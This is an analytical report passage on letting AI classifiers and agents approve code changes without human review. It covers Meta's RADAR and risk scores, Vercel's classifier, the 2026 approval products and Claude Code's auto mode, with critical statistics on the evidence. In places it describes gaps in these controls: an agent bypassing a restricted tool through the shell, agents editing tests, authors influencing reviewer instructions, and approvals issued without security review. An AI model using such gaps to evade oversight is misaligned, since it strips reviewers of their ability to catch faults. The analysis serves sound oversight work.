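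The line count is objective, as Stark says all the criteria are, but the authorisation criterion isn't objective in the same sense. Ona treats a switch to a different AI model as a material change to the policy, which is sensible if the model's interpretation is effectively part of the rule. A more cautious design would check the line count and file paths with a fixed rule, and use the model only to refer additional changes to a person.

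Ona's class is also much wider than a standard change. A standard change is defined by what it does, whereas Ona's criteria list what a change must leave alone. A 900-line rewrite of how a shop calculates refunds could meet all six criteria. The reviewing agent might still escalate it, but the criteria don't require it to.

The policy made approval faster. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of pull requests merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149, while the number of contributors rose from 39 to 43. However, Ona was describing its own product, and it changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. The comparison covers only pull requests with human authors, so it is at best indirect evidence about agent-made changes. Stark gives no count of faults before and after.

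### When the procedure includes an agent

Someone who wants a person to approve every change will object that an agent doesn't follow a fixed procedure. Twenty clean runs are weak evidence about the twenty-first, particularly if the agent's developer has updated the model in between. On this view, an organisation that pre-approves "routine maintenance by the agent" has approved a name for the work without knowing what the agent will do.

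That is a fair criticism of any class defined by the name of the task. The best reply is to approve a tool with narrow limits and the results it may produce, rather than the agent's reasoning. In the checkout example, however well or badly the agent reads the traffic, it can only give the system a whole number from 3 to 10. The tool that sets the number is the fixed procedure, and the agent only chooses a parameter. Virginia Tech's standard doesn't discuss AI agents, but it already accepts automated procedures that vary only in their parameters. Nobody inspects the reasoning of the engineers who choose those parameters today, either.

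The reply works well for the number of copies, but it is weaker when a permitted result can be wrong at a particular moment. The rule lets the agent cut the service from ten copies to three, which is harmless at night but could bring down the checkout at the busiest hour of a sale. A person running the procedure would probably notice the sale. The team could add a limit on how fast the number may fall, then more limits as people think of other problems. Virginia Tech waives approval only when staff use a procedure for its intended purpose, and checking parameters doesn't reveal what an agent intends.

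The limits also have to apply to every route that the agent could take. If an agent has a restricted tool for setting the number of copies but also an unrestricted command line, it can use the command line to get around the restriction. Anthropic similarly warns that blocking its own agent's web tool doesn't stop a command from reaching the network, so it recommends a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach. Its sample settings for regulated companies let every command of Git, the version-control program, run without a prompt, including commands that delete branches, which one of Anthropic's own agents did by mistake. The sample also withholds credentials that an agent would probably need to delete a shared branch, so the protection comes from withholding those credentials and not from approving Git as a tool.

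Even a narrow tool can act on the wrong thing if the records are wrong. A rule that allowed only the deletion of duplicates would not have saved Alexey Grigorev's course data unless it had used better information than his automation had.

The reply fails most clearly for code that an agent writes freely. A bug fix has no equivalent of "from 3 to 10", and a reviewer would have had to judge whether its result is acceptable. Tests cover part of that judgment, as Humble's argument assumes, and exclusions like Ona's rule out some dangerous areas, but neither specifies what the change is allowed to do. Meta, for instance, gives blanket approval only to bulk edits made by a fixed program.

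Repetitive edits can still qualify as real standard changes if the agent writes a script that makes the edit and a person approves the script before a machine runs it. A one-off bug fix gains nothing from this, because the approval would cover only one run.

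## The case for scoring each change

A one-off bug fix may not fit any narrow class, but somebody still has to decide whether it needs a reviewer. Some companies leave that decision to software that scores each change for risk. They consider classes too coarse, because nobody can tell much about a change from its task name or the folder it touches. A pull request in the payments folder might only correct a typo in a comment, while one in the page-layout folder might hide the delivery charge from customers until they have paid.

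### A score built for code freezes

Meta ran into this problem during code freezes, when it limits changes to its systems. Around Black Friday, for example, more people use its services and fewer engineers are available to fix them. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company decided which changes to hold back. A release team at Meta made the decisions at first but couldn't keep up as the company grew. Later, experts listed risky files and folders, and Meta froze every code change that touched them. The lists needed constant updating, and they held back even changes that only edited a comment.

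Meta replaced the lists with the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff is to cause a serious incident. The version in use in 2024 was a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about a diff by a weight calculated from past diffs, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The team started with almost 100 facts and kept about a dozen, including the number of files changed, the complexity of those files, whether an earlier incident involved them, and how many diffs the author has landed.

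The regression didn't use the new code as input, so it could flag a diff that only added comments because an earlier incident involved the same file, and it could miss a coding pattern that regularly caused incidents. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained language models on the title, test plan and edits of past diffs, labeled 1 if they had caused a serious incident and 0 otherwise. They used the probability the model gave to the answer "1" as the score.

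They tested the models on 181,052 later diffs from one part of Meta, of which 305 had caused serious incidents, or about one in 600. Holding back the riskiest 10% of diffs would have stopped 27.9% of the harmful ones with the regression and 42.3% with the best language model, compared with 10% if diffs were picked at random. Holding back the riskiest half would have stopped 84.6% with the regression and 88.5% with the best language model.

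Even with the best model, the safer half contained about 35 of the 305 harmful diffs. Roughly one diff in 2,600 in that half was harmful, compared with one in 600 overall. That is far better, but it still matters at a company that lands thousands of diffs a day.

During a freeze, failing to flag a harmful diff did little damage because people still reviewed diffs before release. A high score only delayed a diff, and the developer could see the reasons for the score, then wait for the freeze to end or ask a manager for an exception. When the same score helps decide whether anyone reviews a diff, a harmful diff with a low score can skip review, one of the checks that might have caught it.

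Few companies could train such a model. Meta's training data contained 855,282 diffs, 1,981 of them harmful, and experts had traced the incidents to their causes by hand. A company with five serious incidents a year would have almost no examples of harmful changes to train on.

### How much a flag can miss

Adams and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the score with an example in which the model flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 diffs in 10,000 would cause an incident, the model would flag 1,000 diffs, including 6 of the harmful ones. The 9,000 unflagged diffs would include the other 4.

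A person who reviews every flagged diff reads 994 harmless ones along with the 6 harmful ones. About one in 2,250 unflagged diffs is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. That is a little less than half the average risk, so calling unflagged diffs "low-risk" makes them sound safer than they are.

If all 9,000 skip human review, the 4 harmful diffs reach users unless tests or another check stops them. Reviewers might have missed all four anyway. If they would have caught one, skipping review adds one incident per 10,000 diffs. But reviewers with 9,000 fewer diffs to read might catch more of the 6 that the model flagged, and the company could then have fewer incidents overall.

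Meta's approval thresholds are stricter than the 10% flag in the example above. They are written as percentiles, so a diff meets a P20 threshold only if its score is among the lowest 20%. Flagging the highest-scoring 10% and approving the rest would correspond to P90.

### How RADAR decides

Meta's current system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), combines the score with several other checks. According to Adams and colleagues, it has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and landed more than 331,000.

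RADAR first identifies whether a diff came from a codemod, from RACER or from a person. A codemod is a tool for making bulk edits, and it may run a fixed program or use a language model. RACER is Meta's AI coding agent. It works from runbooks, which are saved prompts with the instructions and limits for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. The table shows how RADAR treats each source differently, though organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds.

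| Source of the diff | Does a language model review each diff? | Risk threshold | Record required | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod running a fixed program | No | None | None, but people must approve the codemod | None |
| Codemod using a language model | Yes | P20 | None, but people must approve its set-up | None |
| RACER runbook | Yes | P20, or P50 if the runbook is on an approved list | 60 days | 10 to 2,000 diffs |
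| Person | Yes | P5 | None, but the author needs an eligible role and a place in an on-call rotation | None |

Whatever the score, RADAR won't approve changes to open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code that requires additional reviews. For diffs written by people, it also checks the test results and looks for forbidden phrases and file types.

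A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it has caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed enough diffs for its record to be meaningful. This is more demanding than the three successful runs that some organisations require for a standard change. A runbook that causes an incident stops qualifying until 60 days have passed. Two runbooks that make identical edits can be treated differently because one has a history of reverts.

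Meta can also permanently denylist a runbook that has caused incidents or works on a sensitive area. RADAR excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so an agent can't change the test infrastructure without human oversight. Matching names is crude, but it partly addresses the weakness in Humble's argument, which relied on tests that an agent might be able to edit.

The daily caps limit the damage when a trusted runbook goes wrong. A cap of 10 diffs a day limits it much more than the cap of 2,000 for high-volume runbooks with an established record.

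Diffs from runbooks on the approved list face a much looser threshold than engineers' diffs. They need only be in the safer half, while an engineer's diff must be among the safest 5%. This is probably because the runbook has been used for the same kind of job many times, whereas an engineer's next diff could be almost anything.

A diff that meets its threshold also needs approval from a language model that reads the edits. The model checks for signs of safety, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code, and for signs of risk, such as apparent bugs, exposed passwords or a way around a login. It approves the diff only if every change falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the diff goes to a person. However, Adams and colleagues also say that the model can accept changes to what the code does if it judges them correct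 and low-risk, so a change apparently doesn't always have to fall into a safe category.

Approved diffs from agents and other bots land after a delay that Meta can adjust, during which a person can still reject them. For diffs written by people, RADAR has two levels of approval. The first lets the author land the diff immediately and have it reviewed afterwards. A diff that then passes a stricter check can skip the later review, but the author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

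### One agent-written diff

Suppose an agent is following a RACER runbook for removing functions that are no longer called. It finds one that used to shorten photo captions, deletes its 40 lines in a sandbox, runs the build and tests, and submits the diff.

RADAR identifies the source as a runbook and checks its record. In the past 60 days the runbook has landed 1,900 diffs, with three reverts and no incidents. It has landed 212 diffs today, below the cap of 500, and isn't on the denylist. The file contains nothing that RADAR rules out.

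The diff scores at the 34th percentile, partly because an earlier change to the same file caused an incident. The runbook is on the approved list, so its threshold is P50 and the diff passes. Under the default threshold of P20, it would have gone to a person. The reviewing model then classifies the edit as removal of unused code, with a confidence of 9. Nobody objects during the delay, so the diff lands.

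Suppose the agent also tidied up a neighbouring function, which now returns an empty caption instead of reporting an error when the caption is missing. This changes what the code does, so the reviewing model ought to examine the diff more closely and would probably send it to a person. The runbook's good record comes from deletions, so it isn't evidence that this change is safe.

A harder case is a function that only looks unused. An old version of the phone app might still call the server's caption function by name, in a way that a search of the code doesn't reveal. The runbook's record would still be clean, and the reviewing model's input would look like an ordinary deletion. The tests might catch the mistake, but if they didn't, Meta would be relying on its staged release to reveal the errors.

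### What the score contributes

RADAR relies less on scoring than its name suggests. Meta first trusts a class of change, called a runbook, because of its record, and the score and the reviewing model then select individual diffs within that class. At one organisation inside Meta, the threshold for bots is so loose that Adams and colleagues describe it as "effectively bypassing" the score, which leaves the decision to the reviewing model. Meta reports low revert and incident rates for RADAR's diffs, but those rates don't show how much the score contributed.

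A percentile also only compares a diff with other diffs. If agents began writing riskier code across the whole company, half of diffs would still be in the safer half, and a P50 threshold would still admit them unless Meta kept comparing new diffs with an older, safer set. The raw score wouldn't solve this either. Harmful diffs were so rare that Abreu and colleagues raised their share of the training data to one in six examples, which helps a model rank diffs but makes its output a poor estimate of the actual chance of harm.

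The 2024 regression also used the number of diffs the author had landed as a sign of experience. An agent could land thousands of diffs in a month without understanding the system any better. Meta may have changed how the score treats agents since then, but any company copying the idea would need to check what its model counts as experience.

The confidence figure of 8 out of 10 is harder to interpret, because Adams and colleagues don't report how often diffs rated 8, 9 or 10 turned out to be harmful. It is therefore unclear how much safer a 9 is than an 8. An 8 clearly doesn't mean an 80% chance that the diff is safe, since one approved diff in five would then be unsafe. Abreu and colleagues had warned that a language model prompted for a risk score may give inconsistent numbers because it has no overall view of risk. They avoided the problem by training their models on past incidents.

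### Vercel's two labels

Vercel, a web-hosting company, labels each pull request in its largest codebase HIGH or LOW risk instead of giving it a numeric score. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the classifier, which uses Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. The codebase contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboard, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week.

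Vercel argues that code review combines two jobs, agreeing on what to build and checking that it works. It thinks most changes in a mature codebase need only the checking, which AI can do well. This argument is reasonable for a colour change, but the LOW category also includes refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. A refactor can settle how a team will build things for years, and Vercel says people should agree on decisions of that kind.

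The classifier reads each change's edits, title and description. It rates changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as HIGH, and those always need a person. LOW covers changes such as refactors, styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off.

The model has to quote lines from the edits, then explain its reasoning, then give the label. The order matters because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. If the label came first, the model could pick quotations to justify it. In Vercel's example, the model quotes a line that sets a text colour, writes that the pull request only changes the theme, and labels it LOW.

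Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and a change to a path with designated code owners always needs a human review. A team can therefore protect its most sensitive folders even if the model rates changes to them incorrectly.

If the model finds no evidence of risk in the edits, the label defaults to LOW. Yet Vercel also says it tuned the classifier to prefer false alarms, because an unnecessary review does less harm than risky code that nobody reviews. That preference applies when the model finds uncertain evidence of risk, while the default applies when it finds none. The default is more dangerous. Suppose a pull request cuts a page's response timeout from 30 seconds to 3. The one-line edit doesn't mention payments, but it might break the checkout for customers whose banks respond slowly. Without information about those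 banks, the model would have no reason to flag the edit and would label it LOW.

The preference for false alarms is hard to see in Vercel's own figures. The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, so it lets through the other 7% and 8%. It labels only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH. One might expect a classifier biased toward false alarms to let through fewer data-integrity and security changes and to flag more styling and documentation changes. The preference could still exist, because styling changes are easy to recognise, some changes to security code are harmless, and the false alarms may be concentrated in less clear-cut categories.

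Meta's reviewing model has the opposite default, at least in principle, because it must place every change in a safe category before it can approve the diff. Vercel could do something similar by requiring a quotation that supports the LOW label for each changed file and sending the pull request to a person when the model can't supply one. People would then have to review more pull requests, and the share that merge without human review would probably fall below 58%.

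The company was more cautious about technical failures, and a pull request goes to a person if the model crashes or returns an invalid answer. It also introduced the system in stages. For about three weeks, it revised the prompt while the labels had no effect. Engineers could then see the labels and report mistakes, and the software started approving pull requests only after that stage. The company decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate or if the team turned against the system. It reports no reverts among the pull requests that skipped review during the trial.

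### What the 2026 products let a team specify

Companies can now buy this kind of system instead of building it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offered one by June 2026 under the name "Approval Agents", according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes the current version. GitHub added approvals to Copilot in September, and Anthropic launched Claude Approvals on 23 November as part of Claude Ship. Smaller companies sell similar features, as Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* and cubic's documentation show.

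| Product | Limits a team can set | What the software assesses |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Which repositories and file paths it may approve | Whether the pull request is ready to approve |
| Cursor | Highest acceptable risk level, criteria in plain language, policy files for individual folders | Risk, plus the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers if the team turns them on |
| Anthropic's Claude Approvals | How many people each path needs, where Claude may approve, classifiers in plain language | The conditions in the team's policy, which can include findings from Claude's code review |
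| Greptile | Highest acceptable risk level, filters that exclude pull requests | Risk, and whether its own review gave 5 out of 5 |
| cubic | A policy for each repository | Risk, and whether its own review found any issues |

Only some of these products offer a risk level that a team can raise or lower, and that level is less informative than Meta's percentile. Cursor's agent assigns the level, and a team can adjust the classification with a prompt, but Cursor doesn't describe any comparison with past incidents.

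Cursor's policy files also take precedence over the risk threshold. Each folder can have its own file, and the agent gives priority to the one closest to the changed code. If it can't tell which of two conflicting policies is more specific, it follows the stricter one and avoids approving. A policy that allows changes to a documentation folder could let through a pull request that the threshold would have stopped. That makes sense if the people responsible for the folder know more about it than the model does, but a team can't treat the threshold as an upper limit on the risk of auto-approved changes.

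Claude Approvals relies even more on classes. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that a policy sets how many people must approve a change to each path and that the strictest applicable rule takes precedence. Teams can add classifiers written in ordinary language, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. For example, a team could describe what it considers a harmless wording change, and the model would judge each pull request against that description.

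Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, describes the approval levels Anthropic uses for its own code. Changes to written instructions may need no human approval once the automated checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one person, and the riskiest may need two. A team can also decide whether the change's author counts as one of those people. If a path needs one approval and the author counts, nobody else has to look at the change, so an auditor would need to know that setting as well as the number of approvals required.

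The products also read their rules from different places. Claude Approvals uses the policy on the default branch, which holds code the team has already accepted. If a pull request edits one of Cursor's policy files, the agent ignores any loosening and uses the earlier version, or requires a person if it can't find that version. Copilot takes its custom review instructions from the branch under review, which GitHub says lets people test new instructions before merging them. Copilot's reviews were once only advisory, but they can now count as approvals, and the author of a change may be able to influence the instructions Copilot uses to assess it.

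Teams also need to know what happens when a check is missing. Cursor's agent waits up to about eight minutes for the other AI reviewers and doesn't approve the pull request if they are still running. But if a reviewer skipped the latest commit or never started on it, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings. A change can therefore be approved without a security review even when an administrator has turned those reviews on, and the administrator may not realize it.

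Missing information can also block a safe change. In the Cursor forum thread *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a user posted the approval agent's decision on a pull request written by another Cursor agent. The approval agent rated the pull request low-risk, and Cursor's bug-finding reviewer had found no issues, but the approval agent withheld approval because it couldn't find a comment that the reviewer normally leaves. The user wasn't sure whether this was a bug or intended. The refusal did little harm, since a person could still approve the pull request.

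Several vendors let teams try their software before it can approve anything. cubic calls this "shadow mode". Claude Approvals has an "observe" mode, but in a post on a Taiwanese developer site, *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, ryanvale (2026) warns that it can have side effects. If a policy covers every file in a pull request, Anthropic's automatic code review usually skips that pull request unless a matching rule asks for the review, so a team that only meant to observe could end up with fewer reviews than before.

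In observe mode, the check also usually reports a neutral result, which GitHub treats as a pass. The policy can't read automated test results, so ryanvale advises keeping GitHub's own requirement that the tests pass. Without that requirement, a green mark next to "Approvals" might mean only that the software evaluated the pull request and did nothing.

A team can check each change separately without a learned score. *OPA Auto Approve* describes a tool that the UK's Ministry of Justice is building to compare every proposed change to its cloud infrastructure with fixed rules. The rules are policy as code, so people can work out in advance which changes the rules allow. This approach suits infrastructure because the tool can check a structured plan of the proposed changes, whereas a rewritten function comes with no such list of its effects.

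### Scoring direct commands

Anthropic has made auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with classifiers, the default in Claude Code on most of its paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Before the agent runs a command or uses another tool, a classifier checks whether the action looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

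By default, Anthropic's classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the repository's own remote copies as trusted. It lets the agent push code to any branch of that repository, including the default one, so an agent could add code to the main codebase without a pull request if the repository doesn't require one. The classifier still checks the contents of each push and blocks one that would expose a password, for example. Teams that want a person to decide can write "ask" rules, which apply before the classifier and always bring up a prompt.

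Cursor has a similar classifier for commands. Cursor says it can judge the same command differently at different times, and can wrongly allow or stop a command. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the classifier as a convenience and "not a security boundary", and advises anyone who needs strict control to use a fixed list of allowed commands and approve the rest by hand.

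## Whether skipping human approval lets more faults through

Any classifier will sometimes approve a harmful change, and so will any human reviewer. Skipping human approval adds a fault only when a change contains one, the other checks miss it, and a reviewer would have caught it. The number of extra faults is roughly:

```
extra faults = changes that skip approval
             × share with a fault that the other checks miss
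             × share of those faults that a reviewer would catch
```

If 10,000 changes skip approval, 0.5% of them contain a fault, and reviewers would have caught a fifth of those faults, then skipping approval lets 10 more faults through (10,000 × 0.005 × 0.2). Companies that auto-approve changes have mostly published how rarely those changes go wrong. Those figures don't show the share of faults reviewers would have caught, which is what people disagree about.

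### Meta's low revert and incident rates

Meta's data covers by far the most changes. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR, the company's auto-approval system, had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs at one third the rate of other diffs, and RADAR-reviewed diffs caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. The paper doesn't give the number of reverts or incidents behind these ratios.

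The differences are too large to be chance, but they can't show that review was unnecessary, because RADAR tends to select low-risk diffs. Those diffs would have caused fewer incidents than the rest even if people had reviewed every one. Meta's earlier work shows how large this selection effect can be. When Abreu and colleagues tested their best risk model in 2024, the half of diffs it rated safer contained about 35 of the 305 harmful ones, and the riskier half contained the other 270. The incident rate in the safer half was therefore about one eighth of the rate in the riskier half, although people reviewed diffs in both. RADAR also has an AI reviewer look for signs of risk, so selection could plausibly push the ratio well below one eighth.

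Skipping review could do real harm even if auto-approved diffs had one fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs. For example, low-risk diffs might cause one incident per 50,000 diffs when people review them and one per 25,000 when nobody does, while other diffs cause one per 500. Meta would correctly report a ratio of one fiftieth (500 / 25,000), even though skipping review had doubled the incidents among low-risk diffs.

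Meta's way of counting may also make RADAR look slightly better than it is. The rates are per diff reviewed, including about 203,600 that RADAR reviewed but didn't land. Some of those presumably landed later with a person's approval, but others never landed, so they couldn't be reverted. If none of them landed, and if Meta counted only landed diffs in the comparison group, the revert ratio would be about 0.54 instead of a third, and the incident ratio about one in 31 instead of one in 50. The real correction is probably smaller.

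The most relevant evidence is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is ambiguous. That would make the last term of the formula zero, at least for incidents. But the experts judged with hindsight and probably had few incidents to examine. If other diffs still caused serious incidents at the 2024 rate of about one in 600, one fiftieth of that rate would be one in 30,000, or about 18 incidents among 535,290 diffs. Reviewers who normally catch 10% of such faults would still miss all 18 about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15).

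Meta also relaxed its risk threshold from the safest quarter of diffs (P25) to the safest half (P50). Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making it less safe. They report a 60.31% approval rate after the change but no rate from before it, so the size of the increase is unknown. Their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs together, so a rise in faults after the change could be hidden in the total.

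The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be right as stated because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Perhaps human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77% (1 − 1/4.3). If they took 3.3 times as long, it would be about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is mathematically possible.

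### Vercel's zero reverts

Vercel makes a fairer comparison because it looks only at low-risk pull requests. During its trial, 671 pull requests that its classifier labelled LOW merged without human review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted 2 (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

Zero reverts in a sample doesn't mean the true revert rate is zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no reverts among n pull requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A true rate of 0.1% would produce no reverts among 671 pull requests about half the time (0.999⁶⁷¹ ≈ 0.51), and a rate of 0.3% would produce none about 13% of the time.

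Vercel uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions, to set an upper bound on the revert rate. When there are no reverts, the bound simplifies to z² / (n + z²), where n is the sample size (671 here) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 3.84 / 674.84 ≈ 0.0057, or about 0.6%. With more than 400 pull requests a week and 58% of them skipping review, that rate would mean slightly more than one revert a week. The trial is consistent with any rate from zero up to that bound.

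The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant either. If review made no difference, the two reverts were equally likely to fall on any of the 1,184 low-risk pull requests, and the chance that both would fall in the reviewed group is (513 / 1,184) × (512 / 1,183) ≈ 0.19. The result is therefore poor evidence that skipping review is safer. It is also poor evidence that the two rates are the same, because even if skipping review quadrupled the revert rate, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 2.6% of the time, which is just within the usual two-sided 95% limits.

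Vercel calls the reviewed pull requests a control group, but it did not assign changes to that group. Engineers could ask for a review of any change, and some presumably asked when a change worried them. The reviewed group would then contain more of the tricky changes, which would make skipping review look safer than it is. The bias may be modest, because some teams asked for reviews just to share knowledge.

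The 671 unreviewed pull requests were 57% of the low-risk ones alone, so they can't be the 58% of all pull requests in Vercel's title. The 58% must come from a different period or way of counting.

Vercel had planned to stop the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%. This limit was a sensible precaution against a disaster, but the revert rate among low-risk changes could have risen from 0.4% to 2% without triggering it.

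Deployment rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. Vercel traced none of the rollbacks during the trial to an auto-approved pull request. Only one involved an incident, caused by a change to the code that redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change HIGH, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it.

Supporters of auto-approval can fairly cite this incident as a failure of human review. However, the classifier only identified the change as risky, and somebody still had to find the fault. One incident is also very weak evidence of how often reviewers miss faults, and it has no bearing on whether low-risk changes need a reviewer.

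### Ona's speed and Anthropic's reverts

Ona's results are about speed. Stark reports that the median lead time, broadly how long a change takes to reach users, fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1 hours, or 74% by Ona's calculation. This compares the four weeks before the agent approved its first pull request, on 13 March 2026, with the four weeks after, though the post is dated a day before the second period ended. Deployments per week also tripled, from 329 to 1,037, but these figures are just the number of merged pull requests divided by four, so they add no separate evidence.

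Ona merged 3.15 times as many pull requests in the second period, so the share with faults would have had to fall by about 68% to keep the number of faults the same. Stark doesn't report that share. It could have fallen that much, since he says engineers started writing smaller pull requests, but he gives no figures on their size.

Ona considered letting its agent approve some pull requests outright because engineers had accepted 88% of the agent's review comments. That rate measures how often the agent is right when it reports a problem, but the risk of letting it approve changes depends on how often it misses one. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious faults could have a high acceptance rate.

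Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests while the share reverted fell by more than 40%, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. The Tech Portal notes that nobody outside the company has checked that figure. Users are affected by the number of faults rather than the share of changes that have them. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

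Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process. It doesn't separate the pull requests that people approved from those that Claude approved, so the figures can't show what happened to pull requests when only Claude reviewed them. The share reverted might also have fallen because a better model wrote the code. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

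### How closely people read

The argument for skipping approval depends just as much on how little human reviewers catch. Before its trial, Vercel found that people had approved more than half of pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The company concludes that "52% of reviews produced nothing" and calls mandatory review "theater".

That conclusion is too strong. Elsewhere in the same post, the 52% refers to approvals with no documentation, which is a different claim. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have skimmed it, read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or discussed it with the author in person. Even on Vercel's reading, the other 48% of reviews did produce something.

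Vercel's data suggest that some of those reviews mattered. Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, more than four times the share that engineers later reverted (0.2%). Vercel treats the low rate of change requests as a sign that engineers agree with the classifier. Many of the requests may have concerned names or style, but in each case auto-approval would have merged a change that a reviewer thought shouldn't merge as it was.

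*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how review changes as agents write more code. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had tripled since early 2025 while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

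| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved most of the extra changes without it.

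Reverts didn't increase as a share of pull requests. This is better evidence than Meta's in one respect, because human review declined across the whole company, not only for changes that software had selected as safe. But AI review expanded as human review shrank, so the result can at most support replacing some human review with AI review. He and colleagues interpret it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases.

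Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports a similar problem among the company's customers, who say many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company added automated review. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though some probably ignored bad findings without marking them. If most of the findings were real, human reviewers had been missing many problems, or at least not mentioning them. The automated review also flagged issues in 31% of pull requests under 50 lines, so small changes aren't necessarily free of faults.

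### One person and an agent

In open-source projects, often only one person reviews an agent's work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined who took part in 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it. (The reported count, 19,488, is actually 77.1% of the total.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work without adding code. Two or more people took part in only 11.3%.

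The data don't quite show that somebody corrects most agent-written code before it merges. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Codex and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, so some commits that look like a person's corrections may be the agent's own work.

"Reviewed" also doesn't always mean that someone submitted a formal review. Raida and Hou report nearly 22,000 pull requests with a single reviewer, but *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found a formal review on only about 8,100 (24.2%) of the 33,596 pull requests in the dataset Raida and Hou drew on. Most of those single reviewers can't have submitted a formal review, and some may only have merged or closed the pull request.

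In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida said that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that involved more people. These similar rates don't show that a second person is useless, because the single-reviewer pull requests were most often new features, the others were most often fixes, and the data don't cover reverts or later repairs.

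People who know less of the code don't necessarily get more scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the median rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were merging a lot of AI-written code without review. Human comments per thousand lines also declined, which may mean reviewers were paying less attention even when they took part.

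### Signs that review still catches faults

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do pay attention to AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments, on average, than those written by humans. He et al. found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on the same developer's other work in the same month, after adjusting for size. Review of the AI-written ones also took about 20% longer.

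*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. Some of these comments concern real faults, such as missing functions, faulty logic and unchecked inputs. Tests or an AI reviewer might have caught some of these faults without human review, but probably not all.

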